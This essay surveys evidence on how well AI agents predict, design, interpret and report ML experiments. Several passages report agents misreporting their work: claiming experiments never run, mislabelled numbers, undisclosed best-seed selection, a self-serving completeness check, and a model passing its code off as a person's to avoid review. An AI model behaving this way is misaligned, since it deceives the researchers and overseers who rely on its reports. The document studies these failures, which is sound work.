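Researchers who could accurately predict the results of experiments would rarely waste a run. In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether language models could predict the outcomes of AI research, and in much of the work since, models have had to pick the better of two ideas. That choice doesn't show how much better the winner is, so Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked models for numerical predictions in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*

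Three models proposed and carried out 288 changes to programs for eight old machine learning competitions on Kaggle. Five models then predicted the score after each change, without seeing the result. Opus 5.5, the best predictor, got the direction right for 82% of the changes. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the real outcomes, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. All five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2.

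Bansal and colleagues use a simple statistical model to relate R² to the gain from choosing the idea a predictor ranks first. On average, that idea's gain over the average idea is √R² times the best idea's gain over the average idea. This fraction is 70% for Opus 5.5 (√0.49) and 36% for Kimi K3, the weakest of the five.

These percentages may be too high for ordinary research. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the changes to worsen the score, so that outcomes would be spread evenly. Researchers shortlist only ideas that someone hopes will help, and those are probably harder to tell apart.

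Jaffe and Sherburn ran a similar test on 1,173 experiments from TasteVal. They compared the models' error with the error from simply guessing that each score will equal the one before, and with the error that even a perfect forecaster would make because repeated runs differ. The leading models were about halfway between the two. If models keep improving at the same slow rate, they will have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030. The same models improved much faster at experimenting efficiently, which suggests that they gain more from reacting well to results than from predicting them.

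### Old records and better predictions

Experienced researchers have the advantage of having seen many experiments. How much of that advantage could a model get from reading about them? *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) collects 2,653 records of experiments on training and running language models, which together used about 172,000 H100 hours. It calls a model that predicts the outcomes of such experiments a research world model.

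In five of nine settings, Claude Opus 5 ranked untested changes with and without records of earlier experiments from the same setting. The average correlation between its ranking and the true ranking was 0.51 without records and 0.77 with them. Records from other settings also helped, but less.

In one setting where Wang and colleagues compared 13 models, the weakest model with records of past experiments ranked the changes slightly better than the strongest model without them. Raising Opus 5 from low to maximum reasoning effort increased its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, whereas adding records at low effort increased it to 0.89. Some of the models' apparent lack of taste therefore comes from missing context, which a team can supply if it has kept records of its failed experiments.

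Changes that worked elsewhere can still fail in a new setting. One small language model in the study already used the optimiser Muon. A simple statistical method predicted that a variant of Muon would help, because similar changes had mostly helped in other settings. The variant made the model worse, by almost exactly the amount Opus 5 had predicted without any records.

### Whether better predictions lead to better choices

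Wang and colleagues had Opus 5 choose three candidate changes from each group of 16. The average loss from missing the best candidate fell by 58% when the model had records from the same setting, and by 52% when it had records from other settings.

The benefit was smaller over a longer project. Over eight rounds, each with 16 new candidates and three choices, the best improvement found was 15.8% larger with records from the same setting and 11.6% larger with records from elsewhere. With 24 choices, even a poorly informed chooser is likely to find something good. Records also led to good candidates sooner, which matters if the project may have to stop early. Wang and colleagues didn't include human choosers, so it isn't clear whether an experienced researcher would have done better.

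*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) also found a modest gain when a language model chose which candidates a research agent should run on a fixed budget. The agent's average score on a set of ML research tasks rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the model could run small pilot experiments first. As with other proxy experiments, though, results from small pilots may not hold at scale.

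Researchers can also use predicted results to train a model to propose better experiments. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with reinforcement learning, which could require 25,600 proposals. They estimated that testing every proposal on a medium-sized language model would cost more than $16 million, so they used predicted gains as the reward and from time to time ran the proposals with the highest predicted gains to correct the predictor.

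On new tasks with ordinary language models, the resulting 27-billion-parameter model's proposals produced an average gain more than twice that of OpenAI's GPT-6-sol. Its lead was smaller in direct comparisons, where it won 57% of the time, and about 39% of its proposals made the target model worse. The real runs were essential, because when Lin and colleagues left the predictor's records unchanged during training, the predictor ended up ranking proposals worse than chance. This is a risk whenever a model is trained to score well with a predictor.

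Better prediction improves selection when the candidates are changes to a known system and one number measures success. Polanyi's paradox is not a barrier in these cases because past runs provide examples with known outcomes.

### Agents that choose their own questions

Kanke gave models recent papers and let them find a problem to work on, whereas the tests above supplied the problem. Six models each read seven language-processing papers released in August or September 2026, once working alone and once as a team of agents. Each time, they proposed five small experiments, gave the probability that each would pass a threshold they had set, and ranked them. A separate agent then tried to run every experiment, including the lowest-ranked ones. Almost all were limited to 45 minutes on one chip.

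A panel of AI judges rated 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way. About two thirds of the experiments that ran built on the paper, a quarter checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a new direction. On one paper, the four larger models all began with the same check, whether they worked alone or in a team.

The agents' forecasts of their results were more accurate than forecasts based only on how often such experiments usually pass. But a fresh copy of the same model, which had read only the paper and the five proposals, did about as well, so the agents' research before writing the proposals gave them no measurable advantage in forecasting.

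The agents' rankings were less useful. An agent's top-ranked experiment was the judges' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. Taking the experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well, and agents tended to write down the obvious ones first. Their top-ranked experiments were also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

Kanke had no human baseline, and researchers might rank their own ideas just as badly. The agents also knew that every experiment would be run, so they had little reason to order them carefully. The AI judges ranked obvious experiments higher and had seen the results. The finding that many proposals were obvious is better supported than the finding about rankings, because 44% of the proposals also matched lists of follow-ups that models had written from the papers alone.

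Earlier studies give another reason to test ideas before trusting them. In a study by Chenglei Si and colleagues involving more than 100 language-processing researchers, experts who didn't know the source of each idea rated the models' ideas as more novel than human ones. When researchers carried out ideas from that study, the models' advantage disappeared. A short proposal can leave out the difficulty that will make the project fail. The original comparison used models from 2024, so current ones may do better, but a high rating for an untested idea is still weak evidence that it will work.

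There is less evidence about choosing a whole research direction. Kanke cites work by Hasan Baig and colleagues at Anthropic in which models reproduced experts' preferences among research proposals little better than chance. This is discouraging for anyone who wants an agent to choose directions in place of a senior colleague, but it doesn't show that the proposals the experts preferred would have turned out better.

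### Greenblatt's AI research run

Ryan Greenblatt's attempt to automate a hard AI research task in early 2026 comes closest of these examples to a complete project. In his account for Redwood Research, the agents made at best a little over a week's progress, and perhaps only a few days', partly because they had to improve something that people had already optimised well.

Poor ideas, poor choices among those ideas and poor division of effort were mostly what held them back. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and a lot of it waiting for runs. He thought better instructions could easily have prevented some of this waste. Poor judgment was also the biggest obstacle in the small safety research projects he was trying to automate. He often made up for it by having the agents do everything more thoroughly, including a lot of low-value work.

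Greenblatt argued that an AI that uses expensive experiments more efficiently than top human experts has taste at least as good as theirs. He thought this was at least several years away at the rate of progress he saw. But within the year, Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 on TasteVal, which measures efficiency with experiments.

The two results conflict less than they appear to, partly because Greenblatt's agents used much older models. Opus 4.5, which he used early on, needed roughly seven times as much chip time as the experts on the four TasteVal tasks where Jaffe and Sherburn report its score. The best of two or three attempts also may not match what a top expert would achieve, and one chip costs little by an AI company's standards. TasteVal begins from a deliberately weak solution, which leaves many improvements to find, while Greenblatt's agents started after the easy ones had already been found.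 Rerunning Greenblatt's task with Opus 5.5 would show how much of the difference comes from the model.

### How far taste is the obstacle

Given a fixed problem, a clear score and experiments that need few resources, the best model now chooses experiments at least as efficiently as capable human researchers. The claim that AI lacks research taste is therefore too broad, though it was a fair description of the models in Greenblatt's run. The main obstacles now are finding a question worth asking, deciding how to measure progress and recognizing when a gain is only noise. The evidence for these obstacles is uneven. Experts handled noise visibly better than models in TasteVal, but nobody has compared models with people at choosing problems and then followed both sets of choices to their results.

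Weak taste also matters more when experiments are expensive. In Kanke's study, an agent working alone proposed five experiments and had them all carried out for about $15. At that price, a team can run the whole list and choose afterwards, so a poor ranking does little harm. If each experiment needs a large cluster for three weeks, the same ranking could waste three months.

Much useful research may not need exceptional taste. Greenblatt thinks a lot of current progress comes from fairly uninteresting work, so very fast engineers with mediocre taste would speed it up considerably, as long as people still supplied ideas and some of the judgment.

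### Parts of a design that an agent can take over

For the arithmetic experiment, a researcher could already delegate quite a lot:

- Listing rival explanations. The agent will mostly suggest obvious ones, but the duplicates were obvious too once somebody had mentioned them. A bad suggestion costs a few seconds of reading.
- Working out the comparison runs and their settings. The researcher should ask for repeated runs of the unchanged setup first, since models often skip them. It also helps to have the agent write down what it expects and what would make it stop. Opus 5.0 did this when Jaffe and Sherburn made it think for longer between experiments, and it seemed to use its chip time better, though the difference could be chance.
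- Searching for the best version of a method against a fixed score. This is the closest match to TasteVal, and an agent can run the whole loop if the final test uses data it hasn't seen.
- Ranking a long list of possible changes. The agent should get the records of earlier experiments, including failures. Running its top three is safer than trusting its first choice.

The researcher should still choose the question and the measure of success, and decide when to abandon the idea. An agent can draft a measure, but somebody needs to ask whether a higher score would mean that the model had become better at the skill being tested, such as arithmetic.

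Even the smallest of these jobs can be worthwhile. Suppose a list of rival explanations takes 20 minutes to request and read, and one in five lists prevents a wasted 48-hour run. The researcher then spends 100 minutes to save two days of waiting, even though handing over the whole design would have taken longer than doing it by hand.

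## Interpreting ambiguous results

Even a well-designed experiment can produce a result that is hard to interpret. Suppose the researcher trains three models on the arithmetic problems with the easy ones first, and three on the same problems in random order. The easy-first models score 71.6 on average and the others 71.2. Within each group the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, so single runs typically land about half a point from the average.

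### How many runs a 0.4-point gain needs

The runs within a group differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance parts of training, such as the model's starting values. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance alone typically moves it, is:

0.5 × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 0.41

The gain is about one standard error, so the researcher can't tell it from noise. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 1.5.

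To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.4 at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher needs roughly:

seeds per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 ÷ 0.4)² ≈ 25

That is 50 runs, and the researcher has done six. Running the other 44 one after another would take less than two days at one hour each, or 88 days at 48 hours each.

With three seeds per group, the chance of detecting a true gain of 0.4 is only about 12%. Researchers and agents both tend to forget that a result of "no significant difference" would then be almost no evidence against the idea.

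*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that ranking two setups takes tens of runs, while a few are enough to get one good product. A researcher who only wants a good arithmetic model can train six and keep the best, but finding out whether the order of the problems matters takes many more runs.

Many experiments are noisier than this one. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026), the typical standard deviation between seeds was 1.2 points on one image dataset and 2.3 on another. Detecting a gain of 0.4 points would take about 130 seeds per group on the first dataset and 500 on the second. Running both methods on the same seeds and comparing the results in pairs can reduce that number, but only if seeds that give higher scores with one method also tend to do so with the other. In 10 of 12 comparisons between two settings in that study,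 the difference changed sign across five matched seeds.

A longer test doesn't make up for having too few runs. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) treats test questions as repeated measurements of one trained model, so 100,000 questions put to three models still count as three runs.

### Other ways to get the same gain

Chance favours whichever group gets more tuning. If someone tries ten settings of a new method, none of which has any real effect, and runs each once, the best will beat a single baseline run by about 0.8 points on average. Even comparing the best of three seeds with the baseline's average gives a method with no effect a lead of about 0.4 points, which is the entire gain in the example.

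*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) cites a case study in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, and little of the improvement remained without it. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) includes a protocol that would prevent most of this selection. It gives every method the same data, hardware and training time, fixes the baseline's settings before the search begins, and forbids dropping failed seeds.

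Leaked test questions matter most when they reach only one group. The comparison may still be roughly fair if both groups train on them, but if they are only in the file that the researcher sorted by difficulty, the leak will look like a benefit of sorting.

A bug can also affect one group more than the other. Suppose the data loader again drops an incomplete final batch of 16 examples. If the problems are in random order, it drops 16 random ones, but if the easy problems come first, it drops the 16 hardest. If some of those are hard only because their answers are wrong, dropping them could improve the model. Testing the loader on shuffled data would not reveal this effect. In August 2026, The Decoder reported a similar difficulty with agents modernising scientific software. One program produced plausible results overall despite a wrongly scaled correction factor, and in another case a statistical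 calibration test caught a bug that earlier tests of agreement had missed.

A real gain can still have several explanations. Easy problems may teach the model something it needs for the hard ones, or it may help to see hard problems last, just before a test made up mostly of them. Either could produce a training curve that starts behind and finishes ahead. The researcher could distinguish between them by ending every run with the same mixture of easy and hard problems. If the advantage disappears, the second explanation becomes more likely.

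### Steps with and without a ready check

| Step | What an AI can do | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate the standard error and the number of seeds | All of it | Repeat the calculation |
| Launch the 44 extra runs | All of it, given the chips | Compare the settings and logs of the two groups |
| Look for leaks, duplicates and dropped examples | Most of it | Count examples, then rerun after a fix |
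| List explanations and tests that separate them | A useful draft | A colleague can check the logic, but not whether the list is complete |
| Decide which explanation to believe | Argue for one | No ready check, though a further experiment may help |
| Decide whether to stop | Give a recommendation | None, as with a rejected research direction |

The first three rows take less of a researcher's time than the last three. Suppose reading a result takes four hours without an agent, one for the statistics and plots and three for deciding what they mean. If an agent does the statistics and plots, and the researcher spends ten minutes explaining the task and checking the output, the total is 190 minutes, a speedup of 1.26. If the agent also writes a report, and the researcher spends an hour tracing its numbers to the right runs but still needs three hours to interpret them, the total is 250 minutes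 and the speedup is 0.96.

### Tests of models reading logs and data

Few benchmarks test the last rows of the table. *EXP-Bench* (2025) has 461 tasks from 51 published ML papers. In each task, an agent designs an experiment, runs it and draws a conclusion. The original papers make grading possible, but they usually give a polished account that omits the intermediate steps, where most of the ambiguity was.

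*Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) uses tasks closer to everyday work. In one, an agent reads the logs of five attempts to tune a text classifier and recommends whether to continue. In another, a senior researcher tells the agent to report only the one experiment out of twelve that reached p = 0.031. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if the change did nothing. If none of the twelve changes had any effect, there would still be a 31% chance of at least one such result. The agent should notice this, calculate the stricter threshold of 0.05 ÷ 12, or about 0.004, and refuse to report that experiment alone.

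*Inference after coding agents* (2026) had agents carry out a full analysis for a well-known economics study of the minimum wage, and concluded that the way they search for significant results depends on the model and the context. The agents seemed to choose methods partly because they considered the methods sensible, not only because the results were significant. The paper also offers a way to correct p-values for selective analysis.

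The largest test of log reading is *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), which used 682 real training runs. The strongest language models, given the first 20% of a run and a description of the experiment, matched the best curve-fitting method at predicting smooth loss curves and beat it on noisy reward curves. Adding related runs to the prompt cut the error on loss curves by 39%, while giving the models tools helped little. But no monitor could reliably identify a failing run in advance, so models can help to read a curve but can't yet be trusted to stop a run.

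AI agents seem to find it harder to explain results correctly than to get the numbers right. *Position* (2026) describes agents looking for a timing measurement that would identify particles. Four of the 15 agents outside the control group defended their measurement with physics that their own data contradicted. One agent correctly used evidence to reject a false hint that the researchers had planted, then supported its own choice with three claims that its tables contradicted. This is a small sample from physics, but an ML researcher could easily run into the same problem. For example, an agent might correctly conclude that the easy-first order helps but give the wrong reason.

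### Overclaiming in papers written by agents

Audits of AI-written papers find many false claims. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) found papers that described findings not visible in their own figures and reported extra experiments the system had never run, even though its instructions forbade this. These experiments tended to appear in the supporting analysis, which reviewers check less carefully than the main result.

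Newer agents still have the problem. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, for follow-up ideas to 15 of the scientists' own papers in physics, chemistry, scientific ML and related fields. Nine agents each tried to carry out every idea and write it up. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, some for several reasons. In 90 the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the agent claimed work it hadn't done. In 23 the agent used held-out data during development, and 21 contained misleading comparisons or conclusions.

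One false item was enough to fail the integrity check, so the 114 papers that failed aren't all worthless. Results also differed greatly between agents. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, Claude Opus 5.5 passed on four, and six of the nine agents passed on none.

Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts and found that the agents checked their own work too leniently in 58 of them. In one, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its schedule and then built its completeness check from the same schedule, so the check reported that all 41 runs had finished.

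Most of the wrong numbers are real results that the agents mislabeled. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked a sample of numbers from these papers against the agents' files. Of the 53 that lacked support, 47 were in the files but belonged to something else. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they estimated that share at about four in five. The agents had reported one seed's score as the average of three, a standard deviation as a mean, and the baseline's result as the new method's. Other papers described an "identical schedule" for groups whose schedules differed in the logs, or ten seeds where the agent had run nine.

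Errors like these could easily reverse the interpretation of a 0.4-point gain. Searching the files for each number misses most of them: it accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Opus 5.5, shown the most likely matches, accepted 36%. A simple program that compared the words around each number with the labels in the files accepted only 13%, but it also failed to confirm most of the correct numbers. When the program and Opus 5.5 both accepted a number, they were right 51 times out of 52.

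### Two projects judged by the original researchers

A researcher can report every number correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished ML papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents handled the engineering and, as far as the researchers could tell, didn't misrepresent their results. The original papers' authors still rejected both of the agents' papers, partly because the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

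The agents began with reasonable ideas and dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent was trying to detect when a model's input data had changed. After several signals failed, it argued that no such detector could exist. One of the original authors called this "a huge leap". Its conclusion was the same mistake as abandoning the easy-first order after three seeds.

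One agent did run a decisive comparison, but only after an AI reviewer had rejected its draft and demanded stronger experiments. The agent gave a rival method the same training budget as its own method, and the result overturned its paper's main claim. More often, the agents responded to criticism by adding caveats.

There were only two projects, the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the researchers were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself without limit. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same problems. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra reported its work more accurately, doing much better on the integrity check in *Into the Unknown*, though none of its papers met all of the scientists' success conditions.

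### Errors that AI caught

AI review can find real mistakes. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' study, a review with an AI assistant found that one person had labeled four numbers in ways that broke the study's written rules. A second person, who had not seen the first person's labels, had already chosen the corrected label in all four cases.

In the project on changed data, repeating the experiment on a second model seemed at first to reverse the main finding, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the main agents had explicit instructions to double-check their helper agents' work, and they caught five cases in which the helpers had invented or misreported results.

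In each of these cases, the AI could compare a claim with a rule, a calculation or a record, as the five properties would predict. There is much less evidence that AI notices when everyone has settled on the wrong explanation.

### A procedure for reading results with AI

1. Write the prediction before the run. It should include the number of seeds, the smallest gain that would matter and what would count against the idea. Experiments from Kanke's study show why a pass mark alone isn't enough. Four tests of one hypothesis all produced evidence that reviewers read as support, but three agents had set the threshold at 5 points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed. Predictions also have to stay on the record when they fail. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) sets a good example by reporting that its central prediction failed twice, in opposite directions. The case for this step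 rests mostly on logic, since none of these studies compares teams that write predictions with teams that don't.

2. Ask for the source of every number. The agent should name the run, seed and file, and a program should recalculate the averages. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' results support this step well. For the most important score, it is safer to run the code again, as the audit in *ScientistOne* (2026) does.

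3. Ask for rival explanations, and for the results that each one predicts. AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made, but mixed the fatal ones with minor complaints. The researcher should therefore ask which explanation would overturn the conclusion if it were true, and compare each claim with the tables.

4. Ask for the cheapest experiment that would separate the two leading explanations. The equal-budget test shows how useful this can be, though it is only one case. A person should choose the experiment, because the agents preferred qualifying a claim to testing it.

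5. Give the logs to a second reader who hasn't seen the first interpretation. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a study in which auditors looking for hidden flaws in method were right 53.7% of the time with only the paper, little better than guessing, and 81.5% with the records of the work. A different model is probably more useful than a second copy of the first. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Opus 5.5 repeat the integrity check on 30 papers, it disagreed with the original judge, GPT-6 Astra, on eight, while each model nearly always agreed with itself. A disagreement is a reason to look at the evidence, and the researcher shouldn't simply accept the kinder review. Both of Kirgis and colleagues' agents gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer.

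6. Leave the decision to stop with a person. An agent can work out what another 44 runs would cost, but whether the answer is worth that much depends on what the team would do with it. Sorting problems by difficulty costs almost nothing, so the team could adopt the easy-first order without knowing whether it helps, provided nobody reports it as a finding. If the change doubled the cost of training, a possible gain of 0.4 points would probably not justify either the change or the 44 runs.

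## Comparing the predictions with measured results

One way to test the five properties is to rank several kinds of work by them and then compare the ranking with what agents achieved. This is fairer than explaining results that are already known, because it is easy to attribute an agent's success to a good check or its failure to missing context after the fact.

### The ranking that the five properties predict

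The table rates each property of eight kinds of ML task from 0 (works against AI) to 2 (favours AI). In the judgment column, a 2 means that the task needs little tacit judgment.

| Task | Checking | Feedback | Context | Coverage | Judgment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabulate and plot results | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Write a data loader with tests | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Monitor a training run for problems | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
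| Repair a failed job on the company's cluster | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Write inference and serving code | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Design an experiment to separate two explanations | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Interpret an ambiguous result | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose next quarter's research direction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Inference and serving code runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. It gets a 2 for checking because an agent can compare the code's output with that of a slower version known to be correct, and time both. It gets a 0 for coverage because much of it depends on in-house systems that aren't described in public code. Monitoring gets a 1 for checking because a crash is obvious, but nobody can tell whether a strange loss curve is the start of a collapse until the run has gone on longer.

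These ratings are illustrative, and another rater could easily score a task a point or two higher or lower. Adding up the columns treats the five properties as equally important, which nobody has shown. If checking counted double, monitoring, cluster repairs and serving code would all tie at 7. The predictions are therefore firm for the top and bottom of the table but weak for the middle. The ratings were also made after the results below, so a match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast.

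### OpenAI's success rates by length

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how often agents succeed at real research work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI sorted agent activity into Epoch AI's six phases for its September 2026 report. For the November report, it also grouped delegated tasks by its estimate of how long a person would need, and estimated the unaided success rate in each group. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI updated its method for this comparison, so the November rates may not be comparable with the September ones.

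| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents were doing better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks about half as long. Length isn't one of the five properties, although longer tasks usually involve more context and more decisions. Length matters, so any comparison between kinds of work has to account for it.

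OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegated between March and October. Such a change could by itself produce the rise in success rate that OpenAI found, from 23% to 46%. This would happen if agents succeeded at 60% of tidy tasks and 10% of untidy ones in both months, while the tidy share of delegated tasks grew from 26% to 72%.

The bias can also hide some of the improvement, because researchers who come to trust their agents may start giving them harder tasks. A shift as large as the one in the example seems unlikely within seven months, and newer models have improved on tests with fixed tasks, such as TasteVal. Most of the rise is therefore probably real, but OpenAI's figures can't show how much.

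### Monitoring runs and serving models

Success rates for particular kinds of work test the ranking more directly. OpenAI estimated that from August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code.

The ranking correctly puts monitoring above serving code, but by only one point out of ten, while the measured gap is 54 percentage points. Predicting the two rates from ease of checking alone would have reversed their order, since serving code is rated easier to check.

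Task length could explain the whole gap in success between monitoring tasks (79%) and serving tasks (25%) only if the average serving task were about 39 times as long as the average monitoring task. This is a rough estimate from the October figures, in which success fell from 46% in the shorter band to 35% in the longer one, where tasks were roughly twice as long. Statisticians usually compare rates like these in log-odds, the logarithm of successes divided by failures, because a percentage can't fall below 0 or rise above 100. On that scale, the gap between monitoring and serving is 5.3 times as large as the effect of one doubling in length, and 2^5.3 is about 39.

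That seems implausible, but the 39 is a very rough figure because it rests on only two bands. Researchers may also delegate a long task only when it looks unusually easy, which would make length seem less important than it is. If each doubling of length had twice the effect, the serving tasks would need to be about six times as long. That is quite possible, so length could explain a good part of the gap.

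Any difference in results between serving code and cluster repairs is harder to explain with the five properties, because the two tasks have identical ratings. If OpenAI's agents are as good at troubleshooting its infrastructure as its researchers have heard, they do well at repairs but badly at serving code. But the evidence on repairs is mostly anecdotal, with no estimated success rate to compare with the 25% for serving code.

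### The bottom of the ranking

The evidence on the lowest-ranked tasks is mainly about who does the work. High-level planning makes up a tiny share of agents' work at OpenAI, which fits the ranking, but researchers may prefer to do their own planning.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also asked its researchers for their views. They criticised agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas OpenAI sampled from those behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

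The people closest to the work agree with the ranking's bottom rows for now, but report that the gap is closing. They are also judging ideas in hindsight, when it is hard to distinguish the source of an idea from whoever recognised that it was good. If an agent produces fifty suggestions and a researcher picks out one and develops it, the agent has "helped to generate" an insight without showing much judgment.

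### The data loader at OpenAI's success rates

The base example assumed an unaided success rate of 50%. The table replaces that with OpenAI's rates and keeps the other assumptions: 240 minutes to do the task by hand, 20 minutes to explain it, 25 minutes to check the result, and a fresh start after every failure.

| Success rate | Where it comes from | Human time with AI | Speedup | Most time the researcher can spend explaining and checking |
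|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | Monitoring training runs | 95 minutes | 2.5 | 190 minutes |
| 46% | Tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 175 minutes | 1.4 | 110 minutes |
| 25% | Inference and serving code | 225 minutes | 1.07 | 60 minutes |

The last column is p × h, the point at which delegation stops saving time. At a 79% success rate, the researcher can write a careless brief, check the output slowly, and still save time. At 25%, the researcher has only 15 minutes to spare. If checking took an hour instead of 25 minutes, which seems likely for code that has to work under heavy traffic, the speedup would be 0.92, which is a slight slowdown.

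Quick corrections can make up for a low success rate here too. If half of the failures at a 25% success rate need only 15 minutes of correction, the speedup is 1.71. That is higher than the speedup in the middle row of the table, where agents succeed almost twice as often but every failure means starting again.

Mistakes in monitoring also have different effects from mistakes in coding. If an agent misses a crash at midnight, the researcher may lose only a few minutes in the morning, but the chips will have stood idle all night. The sum of human minutes leaves out this idle time, so a speedup of 2.5 for monitoring could overstate the benefit.

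Longer tasks probably also take more time to explain and check. If a task takes six hours by hand, and explaining and checking each take 50% longer than in the base example, the speedup is 0.95 at the March rate of 13% and 1.19 at the October rate of 35%. On these assumptions, delegating the task would have wasted a little time in March and saved a modest amount in October.

### METR's messiness scores

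An older study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), tested a similar idea with the tasks held fixed. In it, METR introduced the time horizon and then examined whether length alone made tasks hard. METR scored its longer software and ML tasks on 16 factors that tend to make real work "messy", with one point for each.

Several of the factors resemble the five properties. A task got a point if it had no way to verify the answer, if the instructions didn't spell out how METR would score it, if the agent had to find information, or if the situation was unlike common ones. Other factors have no counterpart among the five, such as mistakes that can't be undone, limited resources and an environment that changes while the agent is working.

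Agents did worse on messier tasks than the length of those tasks would predict. Each extra point on the messiness score was associated with a success rate roughly 8 percentage points lower, and messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained. This evidence is useful because METR chose the tasks, so researchers' habits of delegation couldn't distort it. It supports the general claim that properties other than length matter, but a single messiness score doesn't show which of the 16 factors lowered the success rate.

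Messiness made METR's tasks harder for agents, but agents improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones. The tasks covered only a narrow range of messiness. They averaged about 3 out of 16 and none scored above 8, while METR thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The result is therefore weak evidence about the tasks in the bottom rows of the prediction table. The models are also long out of date, so only the pattern remains useful.

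### Anthropic's assessments of its own models

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, a long report on testing and risks that assesses how much of Anthropic's own research the model could do. The conclusion has hardly changed during 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, from June, puts the model well below the company's human engineers. The card for Opus 5 rates its AI research abilities as comparable to those of Mythos 5 and "not close to substituting" for research scientists and engineers. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again placed the model well below the company's research scientists and engineers.

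That judgment is about replacing a whole person, who has to handle every row of the table. A model could be excellent at the top five rows and still be far from replacing a person. The examples in the June card are more informative about where the gains fall. Mythos 5's useful work included translating the prompts for a safety evaluation, adding a setting to two Claude Code tools, and making an evaluation pipeline more robust from a single prompt. These are well-specified jobs whose results somebody can inspect. Another example, investigating a new way to steer a model's behaviour, sounds closer to open research.

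The card also gives five examples of the model falling short of a human researcher. It reported that a production release was healthy without checking properly, reported testing its work end to end when it hadn't, and announced a security problem based on a test it had never run. It also tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review, and nearly disrupted a meeting because it didn't check its memory, which contained a solution.

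Most of the five involve a check that would have taken little effort and that the model skipped or tried to avoid, and none involves code too hard for the model to write. This complicates the prediction about verifiability, because a good check raises the success rate only if the agent runs it and reports the result honestly. A researcher who can't rely on that has to spend the full v on every task. The September card reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. However, Anthropic picked all of these examples, so they show kinds of success and failure but not how common each is.

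Anthropic's newest card, from November, covers Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card's account of an exercise in which teams of biologists worked with the model. The model was highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work and misjudged which technical details mattered. The exercise wasn't about ML, but the five properties predict the same split between analysis and judgment. AI assistance should have trouble with the same rows of the table in a field where experiments are slow and expensive.

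Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic's decision that the model remains below its second autonomy threshold, and cites an outside estimate by METR of how much research at the company has sped up. METR spent 11 weeks on the estimate and, according to The Rundown AI, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR's estimate of the rate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from other companies.

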